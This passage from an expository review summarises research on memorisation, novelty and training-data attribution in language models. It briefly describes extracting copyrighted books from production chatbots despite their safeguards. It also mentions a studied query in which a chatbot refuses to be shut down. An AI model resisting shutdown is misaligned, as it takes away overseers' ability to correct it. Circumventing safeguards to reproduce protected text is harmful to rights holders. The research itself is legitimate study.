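Most of the disagreement over long runs probably comes from the baseline. RAVEN used held-out text from the same collection as the training text. When Merrill and colleagues tried that with the Pile, they found that a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4 per cent matched it for all 1,000 of their tokens. Pythia's text was more novel than this baseline at every length, so with it they would have reached the same conclusion about long runs as McCoy and colleagues. But they judged the held-out text to be contaminated with duplicates and switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. RAVEN's baseline may have had the same flaw, since near-identical articles, such as those on the Boat Race, could easily have ended up in both the training and held-out text.

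The newer baseline also has a problem, because some of Pythia's extra copying may reflect the kind of document it was writing rather than a greater tendency to copy. Many of the long runs that Pythia copied were software licences and lists of standard code files. One 64-token stretch of the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Programmers paste that licence into their files too, but people posting on Reddit do not.

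Sampling can't explain the disagreement over long runs. McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only from the 40 likeliest words, which should have made the text less novel, yet it was still more novel than human text. Sampling may explain the disagreement over short runs. When Merrill and colleagues restricted sampling in similar ways, Pythia's short runs also became less novel than the human ones. A larger corpus also contains more chance matches for both human and machine text, so the percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable.

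### Paraphrase

Both studies count exact matches. If a model reproduces a 20-word sentence from the corpus but replaces every fifth word with a synonym, every run of five words contains a replacement, so the sentence will probably score as entirely new at n = 5, although its meaning is the same. The problem is just as bad in code, where renaming every variable doesn't change what the program does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and an exact-match search no longer ranked the true source first.

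Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched for neighbours in meaning instead. They used an embedding, a function φ that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output y is its distance from the closest document d in the corpus C:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

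The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This is the simplest form of nearest-neighbour search, run over the whole corpus.

The models were the 360-million- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose training data are public. The researchers cut the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens and computed an embedding for each, which took about 20 terabytes of storage. For each generated text, they retrieved the 100 closest chunks. They then used a slower program to compare pieces of the output, 50 to 500 tokens long, with those chunks token by token, and kept the best score for each piece.

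Raw scores of this kind are hard to interpret, because retrieval programs tend to favour short documents and information near the start of a document. The researchers therefore ran 1,210 human-written documents, again from Reddit and scientific papers, through the same procedure:

calibrated score = similarity of the output's best match ÷ median similarity for human text

A score of 1 means that the output is about as close to the corpus as human writing is. When SmolLM continued a human document from its first 1,000 tokens, it scored about 1 at every length. SmolLM2's output was slightly closer to the corpus. Without a prompt, both models produced text that was closer to their training data, though this closeness mostly declined as the pieces grew longer. Later training on instructions made the models' output more novel, and this was also true among correct answers to test questions.

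Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had suggested. "Draw on" is too strong, because a similarity score can't distinguish reuse from two writers covering the same subject. The human documents also had close neighbours in the corpus, and nobody supposes that their writers consulted it.

The search can also miss matches. To check that 100 chunks were enough, the researchers showed that the best match usually came from the first 20. This suggests that chunks just outside the top 100 are unlikely to contain a better match, but a paraphrase that the embedding places far away would never reach the second program. A response can also score as highly novel without adding much. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, SmolLM2 earned a high novelty score by adding a warning and some advice to an answer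 about swallowing chewing gum.

### New wording and good writing

A string of random words is highly novel by any of these measures, so novelty counts as evidence of ability only if someone also checks that the text is good.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured originality alone, but more thoroughly than a plain n-gram count. For each word in a text, their program asks whether the word lies inside any run of at least L words that also occurs on the web. The share of words for which the answer is no is the text's L-uniqueness, and their Creativity Index adds this up over a range of lengths:

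Creativity Index = Σ uniq(x, n), for n = L, L + 1, L + 2, …

If we treat letters as words and reuse the earlier toy corpus, "lloyd" has a uniqueness of 2/5 at L = 2, because the match "llo" covers its first three letters. At L = 4, its uniqueness is 5/5.

The researchers compared five models, including ChatGPT, with published novelists, poets and speakers, using 900 million web documents as the reference. The index for human writing was 52 per cent higher than for the models' output in novels, 31 per cent higher in poems and 115 per cent higher in speeches. When the program also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102 per cent, so a good deal of the models' apparently new wording resembled existing text in content. The models' matches were also concentrated in fewer documents, with about 13 accounting for half of a typical machine text and about 41 for half of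 a human text.

These results come closest in this section to what the retrieval hypothesis predicts. But Lu and colleagues also found that *The Hunger Games* scores 35 per cent higher than *Twilight*, and that difference doesn't suggest that *Twilight* was written by retrieval. A low index can result from copying, but it can also result from using many common phrases, which a model trained to predict the most likely next word is likely to do.

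The studies also disagree about the effect of later training. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered the index by 30 per cent when only exact matches counted, but by only 9 per cent when paraphrases counted too. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found the reverse: later training raised the share of new five-word runs in OLMo-7B's lines of poetry from 41 to 71 per cent. They suggest that the results differ because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web corpus. *Beyond Memorization* compares only one pair of models, so the question remains open.

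Padmakumar and colleagues also put quality into the score. If o is the share of n-grams that are new and q is a quality rating between 0 and 1, which they obtained from GPT-4o, their measure is the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

The combined score for new wording and writing quality is low whenever either is low. Raising the temperature increased the score at first, as the wording became less familiar, and then lowered it as the text became incoherent. Before later training, the models scored below the human examples on average in most of the comparisons. Larger models scored higher, mainly because they wrote better rather than because their wording was newer.

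Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, recruited 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely, because a language model is a doubtful judge of writing. Half of the passages in the main study came from *The New Yorker*, and OLMo models wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. The writers marked whether each selected expression made sense, fitted its context and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. The study collected 7,542 judgements according to its ICLR 2026 abstract, or 8,618 according to a revised text that also counts a small follow-up.

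Unusual wording was associated with creativity, but only weakly. The writers found only 7 per cent of all the selected expressions original, so a high proportion of uncreative expressions was likely in any group. Even so, they judged about 91 per cent of the quarter with the most unusual wording not to be creative, which rules out n-gram novelty as a stand-in for creativity. They admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its wording is common, and rejected GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" despite its new wording.

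For the two OLMo models, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. Human writing showed no such pattern. This is some evidence that these models performed worst when their wording was least familiar, as the retrieval hypothesis would predict. The follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found a similar tendency, but five passages from each model were too few to establish it. The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative were about half as high for those two models as for the human authors.

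### What a match can show

Most of the firm results come from models whose developers published their training data, and few such models are large. To study GPT-2, McCoy and colleagues needed OpenAI to give them the corpus. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not release their corpora, so outsiders cannot establish that a sentence from one of those models is new. Lu and colleagues tried to work around this limitation for GPT-4 by comparing its output with text written by other models. This comparison measures how closely GPT-4's writing resembles theirs, but does not show whether GPT-4 copies its training data.

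Anyone can now quickly search an open training corpus for text that matches a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds, within about five seconds, the long and unusual runs of words that also occur in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. In a story written in the style of Tolkien, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model might have written the same sentence without that page, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the output, which takes other methods to establish.

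A failure to find a match is also hard to interpret. The text may follow a rule the model has learned, or it may paraphrase a training passage that the search missed. It may also be noise, because raising the temperature makes a model's output more novel without changing what the model has learned.

In another OLMoTrace example, OLMo correctly solved a competition mathematics problem. One step calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found that line of working, word for word, in the model's training data. The model may have reproduced the line from its training data or done the calculation itself, and the text would be the same either way.

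## Recovering memorised training text from models

Researchers get clearer evidence of copying when they pick the passage before the model writes anything. They give the model the opening of a passage they know or suspect it trained on, and check whether it continues word for word.

### Testing a single passage

The standard test uses a 100-token passage from the training corpus. Researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens, then take its most likely token at every step. If the next 50 tokens it generates exactly match the rest of the passage, they count the passage as extracted. They treat this as evidence of memorisation because 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is normally too long a run to match by chance.

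The standard test gives only a yes or a no. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a probabilistic version, which asks how likely the model is to write the exact continuation y₁ … y₅₀:

p = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(y₅₀ | prompt, y₁ … y₄₉)

If a continuation had three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product would be 0.36, and the model would write the continuation exactly in about 36 attempts out of 100. A program can calculate this product without generating any text, by running the original passage through the model once and reading off the probabilities. Over 50 tokens, the product is usually tiny. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.001, which for 50 tokens requires a geometric mean probability of about 87 per cent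 per token.

The two tests can give different results. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 gives the exact continuation of a sentence a probability of 0.143, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. The standard test records a failure because choosing the most likely token at each step leads to slightly different wording. Two near-identical versions have probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the chance of getting the sentence exactly or almost exactly right is at least 0.358. When the researchers allowed small edits, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

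Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on with 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the passages it had seen and an estimated 1.84 per cent of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. With 50-token continuations, it reproduced 0.74 per cent of the seen passages and only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

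### What makes a passage memorable

This line of research began with *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with short strings from the web and searched Google for its output. They could confirm recovering only about 0.00001 per cent of the training set, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). But *SoK* cites a later finding by Carlini and others that another model, GPT-J, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, a share 100,000 times larger. The later researchers prompted the model with its own training text, which an outsider usually doesn't have. GPT-2 may also have reproduced far more than anyone could confirm with a search engine.

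Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, the passage occurs more often in the corpus, or the prompt is longer. Each relationship is log-linear, so every tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of text reproduced. The pattern was less consistent when they compared different families of models.

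In the 2025 book study, 50-token prompts could extract passages covering about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and 800-token prompts could extract nearly 80 per cent. A longer prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only bring out what they already hold. Extraction figures are therefore lower bounds on memorisation, and a failed test doesn't show that a passage is absent from the weights.

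The repetitions need not be exact, because near-duplicates can combine in the "mosaic memory" mentioned earlier. Suppose 20 websites carry the same press release and each editor changes a different word. No site has the original text, but at least 19 of the 20 agree on each word, so training still pushes the model towards the original. A nearest-neighbour generator that weighted the 20 versions equally would also favour the original, giving each of its words a probability of at least 0.95. Blending stored text, as the retrieval hypothesis proposes, would therefore produce a passage that no single document contains.

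Some researchers, including Morris and colleagues, object to treating extraction as evidence of memorisation because models can reproduce text whose exact wording was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that such work overlooks near-duplicates. They count a passage as training data if the corpus contains a sufficiently similar version.

### Memorisation in code models

Verbatim tests miss memorised code when its variables are renamed, so Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight code models without asking them to recite anything. They took tasks from 19 public benchmarks and made increasingly altered versions by rewording the instructions or renaming variables. Their score is the largest drop in performance between one level of alteration and the next. They reason that performance should drop abruptly if a model has memorised a problem,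 but not if it has learned how to solve it.

The model StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above its scores on the other code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's training data included APPS, but the data also included CodeContest, another of those benchmarks, and the model's score there was not similarly high.

The low scores are just as hard to interpret. Researchers had long suspected that two benchmarks, Defects4J and CVEFixes, had leaked into training data, yet both had unusually low scores, with CVEFixes below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to generalise from these problems, but concede that a model trained on a problem very many times may handle small changes to it without having learned anything general. A model that failed every version equally badly would also score zero, and a high score may only mean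 that the model has learned little about the subject. The study is a useful measure of how brittle the models are, but it can't establish what they memorised.

### Recovering whole books

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They began a new 100-token test every ten characters, or about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the share of each book covered by continuations that reached a given probability.

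| Model | Book | Share at p ≥ 0.01 | Share at p ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2 per cent for the two Llama models in the table even at the lower threshold of 0.001. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, although the researchers could extract from it only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from Books3. Size only partly explains how much a model memorises, since coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B but only 4 to 6 per cent for models of similar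 size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Differences in the training data, such as how often a book is repeated, may account for some of this gap.

The researchers also ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these books, no continuation reached a trillionth of the 0.001 threshold, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations.

These tests recover a book in fragments, and each prompt needs text from the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to extract all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B in one run, starting with only the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several likely continuations and finally picks the most probable. Their program fed the model's output back as the next prompt, and inserted a new chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop at the end of a chapter.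 The output nearly matched the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling.

A model that can do this has almost certainly stored the book in some form. But at 3.6 bits per parameter, the text would take up far less than a thousandth of the model's capacity, so we can infer very little from this about what the rest of the weights hold.

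The companies behind commercial chatbots add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They used 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, plus a new novel as a control. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words in the right order. They recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94 per cent of each of three other books, of which only *1984* is still in copyright in the United States. They recovered none of the control novel.

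Most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and a model that refuses may still have memorised the text. The results are also weak evidence of what these models write in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately tried to extract famous books that another model was known to recite, and mostly reported their most successful runs. When Pythia wrote freely, most of its ten-token sequences did not appear in its training data.

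### How much of a book is in the weights

A March 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, claimed that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. By Cooper's account, the paper counted any match of five or more words and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Given a summary in which Frodo and Sam decide to go down to a marsh, a competent model may well produce several consecutive words of the original without having memorised them.

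Cooper has competing measurements, so this verdict is not neutral, but the Wikipedia experiment supports it. If a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions were false positives, five-word matches are unlikely to be more reliable. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real.

Cooper and Swanberg's team, by contrast, counts passages as memorised even when nobody could realistically extract them. The team paired books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest probability the model gave any 50-token continuation in the later book as the threshold for memorisation in the earlier one. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, and 68.5 per cent of the book exceeded it in Llama 3.1 70B. Only 12.3 per cent of the book lay in passages that the model would almost certainly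 write exactly within 100,000 attempts. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, reaching the same certainty at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Whether the remaining 56 per cent is "memorised" depends on how low a probability one is willing to count. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens works out at about 38 per cent per token, compared with 87 per cent at the threshold in the earlier book study. The model predicts these passages at least as well as anything in the unseen book, so it has probably retained something about them. Some of that could be knowledge of the characters and plot, which it could also have learned from reviews and summaries. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching books by author is only a best effort.

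Courts have so far disagreed about whether a model contains the works it trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held in GEMA v OpenAI that memorised material in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image generator was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the images. The Munich ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

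## Tracing an answer back to training documents

Most of what a chatbot writes is not recitation, so extraction tests can't show where it came from, and a page found by text search did not necessarily cause the answer. It is more direct to ask how the model's answer would have changed if the developers had left a document out of the corpus or counted it twice. If the model retrieves, a few documents that contain the answer should have a large effect. If it has learned a procedure, many documents should each have a small effect, and the same ones should affect many different answers.

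### The influence function

The obvious test is to retrain the model without the document, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone. Let w be the weights, f(w) the log-probability that the model gives to an answer, and L(z, w) the loss on a document z. The influence of z on the answer is

I(z) = −∇f(w) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

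The last factor, ∇L(z, w), is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on the document fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the fact that one more document shifts the weights less in directions where the loss over the whole corpus curves more sharply. The first factor, ∇f(w), converts the shift in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability. Researchers usually scale the score to one extra copy of the document, so a score of 1 means the answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable.

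Influence measures how much removing a document would change the model, given the rest of the corpus. In the one-weight model that learned to double numbers, removing any one of the three training examples leaves the weight at 2, because the other two still determine it. Each example therefore has zero influence, although Domingos's formula attributes part of the model's answer to each of them. Similarly, if a speech appears on 10,000 web pages, each page may have little influence even if the model has memorised the speech.

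For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to get around this problem at the scale of large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They replaced H with a simpler matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to make it invertible. They then treated the layers as independent of each other and built each layer's matrix from much smaller ones. They also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The method still has to compute a gradient for every candidate document, so they searched only a sample of the corpus.

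### From shared words to shared ideas

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scanned at least ten million training sequences of 512 tokens. Influence was unevenly spread but was rarely concentrated in a handful of sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences (100,000 in a scan of ten million) accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Sequences rarely scored above 0.1, which corresponds to making an answer about 10 per cent more probable.

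The kind of document that influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. For a word problem about a girl selling hair clips to her friends, an influential sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that secure a lift, while one for the largest model worked out how many friends some girls had on average. In another query, a chatbot refused to be shut down. The smallest model's influential sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with that query, and one of them came from a report on Israeli coalition politics. The largest model's included a science-fiction scene with a talking computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert. For simple facts, such as which index economists use to measure inflation, even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the answer.

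This is evidence that larger models draw on more than wording, though the lists are partly curated. Many top-scoring sequences looked irrelevant, with their influence concentrated on a few tokens, so the researchers usually filtered them out. They say it is unclear whether those high scores were errors or reflected real effects.

A document can strongly influence an answer without being copied, because it can raise the answer's probability by shifting weights that many answers use. The desert story, for example, contains nothing that the chatbot repeated. The method can also detect copying. When Grosse and colleagues gave the models six famous quotations, the top 100 sequences all contained near-identical passages. But the size of a score doesn't reliably show whether text was copied. The top sequence for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored 0.009, while a general article about designing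 AI agents scored 0.126 for a chatbot's answer that it did not contain. Part of the difference comes from length, because a longer answer has more log-probability to gain.

The method also revealed an odd limitation involving word order. The researchers invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much different made-up training sentences would help the model complete it. Rewording made little difference as long as the name came after the description. If the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone. The same happened with translation. An English passage followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence score of 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. Swapping the order reduced the score to 0.030, little more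 than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

If a model had learned the fact as a relation between two things, it should benefit from training text that mentions them in either order. A stored continuation works in only one order, so this result favours something like retrieval for facts. Influence functions could be missing a slower kind of learning, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, but controlled training has produced the same asymmetry, known as the reversal curse.

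### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison of recall with reasoning. The researchers used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each answer, they ranked 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by influence. Each model got 40 factual questions, 40 reasoning questions and 20 controls. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The researchers chose tasks on which the models scored at least 80 per cent, and measured influence on the whole written solution.

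They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions with answer found | Reasoning questions with answer found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

A reasoning answer counted as found even if its steps were scattered over several documents, as they were in every success in the second column. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure.

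The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions tended to show how to solve the problem. Documents giving the slope procedure, in code or as an equation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. The same documents appeared repeatedly for questions with different numbers. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that scored high for one reasoning question tended to score high for others of the same type. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. Control questions that looked like the reasoning problems but already contained the answer mostly didn't show it either, so superficial resemblance can't explain much of the correlation. Some of it did seem to come from the way the steps were formatted.

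A nearest-neighbour generator that matches wording and topic could find a page about slopes, but it could not find the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) by averaging the page's contents, because that requires subtracting the numbers. The result therefore counts against plain retrieval. It fits Chollet's account at least as well as any stronger claim, since a model that retrieved a stored slope program and ran it on new numbers would presumably depend on the same documents. Ruis and colleagues claim only that the procedures carried over within one type of problem.

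For factual questions, the influential training documents often stated the answer. This is close to retrieval, though not necessarily to copying. Some of these documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese.

The comparison is limited because an answer can't appear in the top 500 if it isn't among the 5 million documents. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found steps of the solution outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so in those cases the model had been trained on the step but apparently did not depend much on that document. For slopes and equations they found only three such steps, which makes the missing answers much less informative. How common a fact is may also matter. Few pages give the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, so each could have more influence, but so many pages imply that 7 − 4 = 3 that no single one would have much, even if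 the model retrieved the answer.

Ruis and colleagues consider another explanation, that the models rely on rare documents for reasoning and the sample missed them. They think this is unlikely for simple sums, and it would not explain the correlations. One of their own results, however, is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning drew on a broader base of documents. In the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. They suggest that this could be noise, or that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it.

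### Tracing performance to corpus statistics

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, avoided influence functions for their main test and counted phrases instead. They paired a phrase from each question with a phrase of similar meaning from its answer, and counted how often the two occurred in the same document of the Pile:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

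They then compared these figures with the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answer phrases. They call a positive correlation between the two distributional memorisation, meaning that the model's preferences follow the corpus. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), and insignificant for translation. It increased with model size only for trivia. Training documents also mattered most for trivia and least for translation in a separate estimate based on gradients.

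The balance between recall and generalisation therefore seems to depend on the task, as Ruis and colleagues also found. But Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the absence of a correlation, and a model's output can also differ from its training data because it is wrong. Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the school mathematics problems in the study, so the novelty of their answers to those problems is poor evidence of reasoning.

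Similarity searches show that "facts are retrieved, reasoning is new" is too simple a description of model output. Davydov and colleagues found that, for most SmolLM models, correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were further in meaning from the corpus than the reference answers were. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were about as close to the corpus as the reference solutions. These findings don't refute the influence results, because a model can learn a fact from one page and explain it in words unlike any page.

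### Whether the estimates predict retraining

Influence functions rely on an estimate that is valid only for small changes near the final weights. They also assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Grosse and colleagues tested whether their scores predicted how a trained model would change if someone nudged it towards a document while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. The scores predicted this change well, but the researchers did not test whether it matches what happens when a model is trained from scratch without the document.

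Ruis and colleagues did retrain a model, but only at the fine-tuning stage, the shorter training that follows the main run. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension questions, removed the examples that most influenced its answers, and repeated the fine-tuning five times. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples, chosen at random or by gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian.

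| Test | Examples removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, gradient similarity | Accuracy, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

The influence scores picked out examples that mattered, but these were large groups of examples. The results don't show that the method can predict the effect of removing one document from a corpus of trillions of tokens. Checking attributions by retraining takes a lot of computation when they cover the main training run, even with small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time for this check.

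In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test for the main training run. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern was the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". If a model learned the pattern or fact only when trained on those sentences, an influence function should rank them highly. The high-ranking examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself, and their relevance varied with the method and the task.

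Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier work in which an ordinary keyword search was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a given fact. The gap may partly reflect different aims, because the document that states a fact most clearly isn't necessarily the one the model learned it from. A deeper problem they describe is that two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, so the effect of removing one document may be too small to measure even by retraining without it.

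These findings weaken claims about single documents more than claims about patterns. The result on slopes remains fairly well supported, because the same kind of document recurred across 20 questions and two models. The method may still miss some kinds of learning entirely. Grosse and colleagues expected it to fail when several parts of a network have to change together, as when a circuit forms. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) has since traced components inside models to training data, and reports that experiments changing the data confirmed that particular examples affect how circuits form.

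Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures, and may not need a corpus that covers every case. An influence ranking can't establish this because, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues, the examples that most influenced a model in past training may not be the best ones to train it on next. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested a related idea by training models on abstract procedural data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. This improved the later training in several domains, even though the abstract data contained no facts about the world for the models to retrieve.

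## Experiments that control what the model was trained on

Influence scores are estimates, and researchers can usually compute them for only part of a commercial corpus. They can avoid both problems by writing the training data themselves. Because they then know every example, they can test the model on questions whose answers appear in none of them. If it answers correctly more often than chance, it must have generalised.

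Some researchers train a small model from scratch on artificial text. Others fine-tune an existing model on facts about invented people or places, which can't have been in its earlier training data. Fine-tuning lets researchers study larger models, but they control only the last stage of training. In both kinds of experiment, a failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model might have learned the ability from different data.

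### Facts that work in one direction

The influence scores for Zorald Pfaff, the invented president of Astrobia, suggested that a model learns a fact mainly in the word order it reads. Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested this directly in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. Then they asked the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, about the facts in both directions.

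| Order in the training sentences | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder than a name to reproduce exactly. The scoring does not explain the zeros, because when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training sentences. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts in both orders.

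GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79 per cent of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This test is less controlled because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

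The researchers suggest a cause but did not test it. When a model trains on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", it lowers its loss by predicting the title from the name. The update may therefore add information about the title to what the model computes from the name. Predicting the name from the title would not lower the loss on that sentence, so the update need not add the reverse link.

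A nearest-neighbour generator would fail in the same way, but an ordinary search engine would not, because it could find the training sentence from either half of it. The models can answer the reversed question when the sentence is in the prompt, so they have learned how to reverse a statement, but training does not apply that rule to the statements they store.

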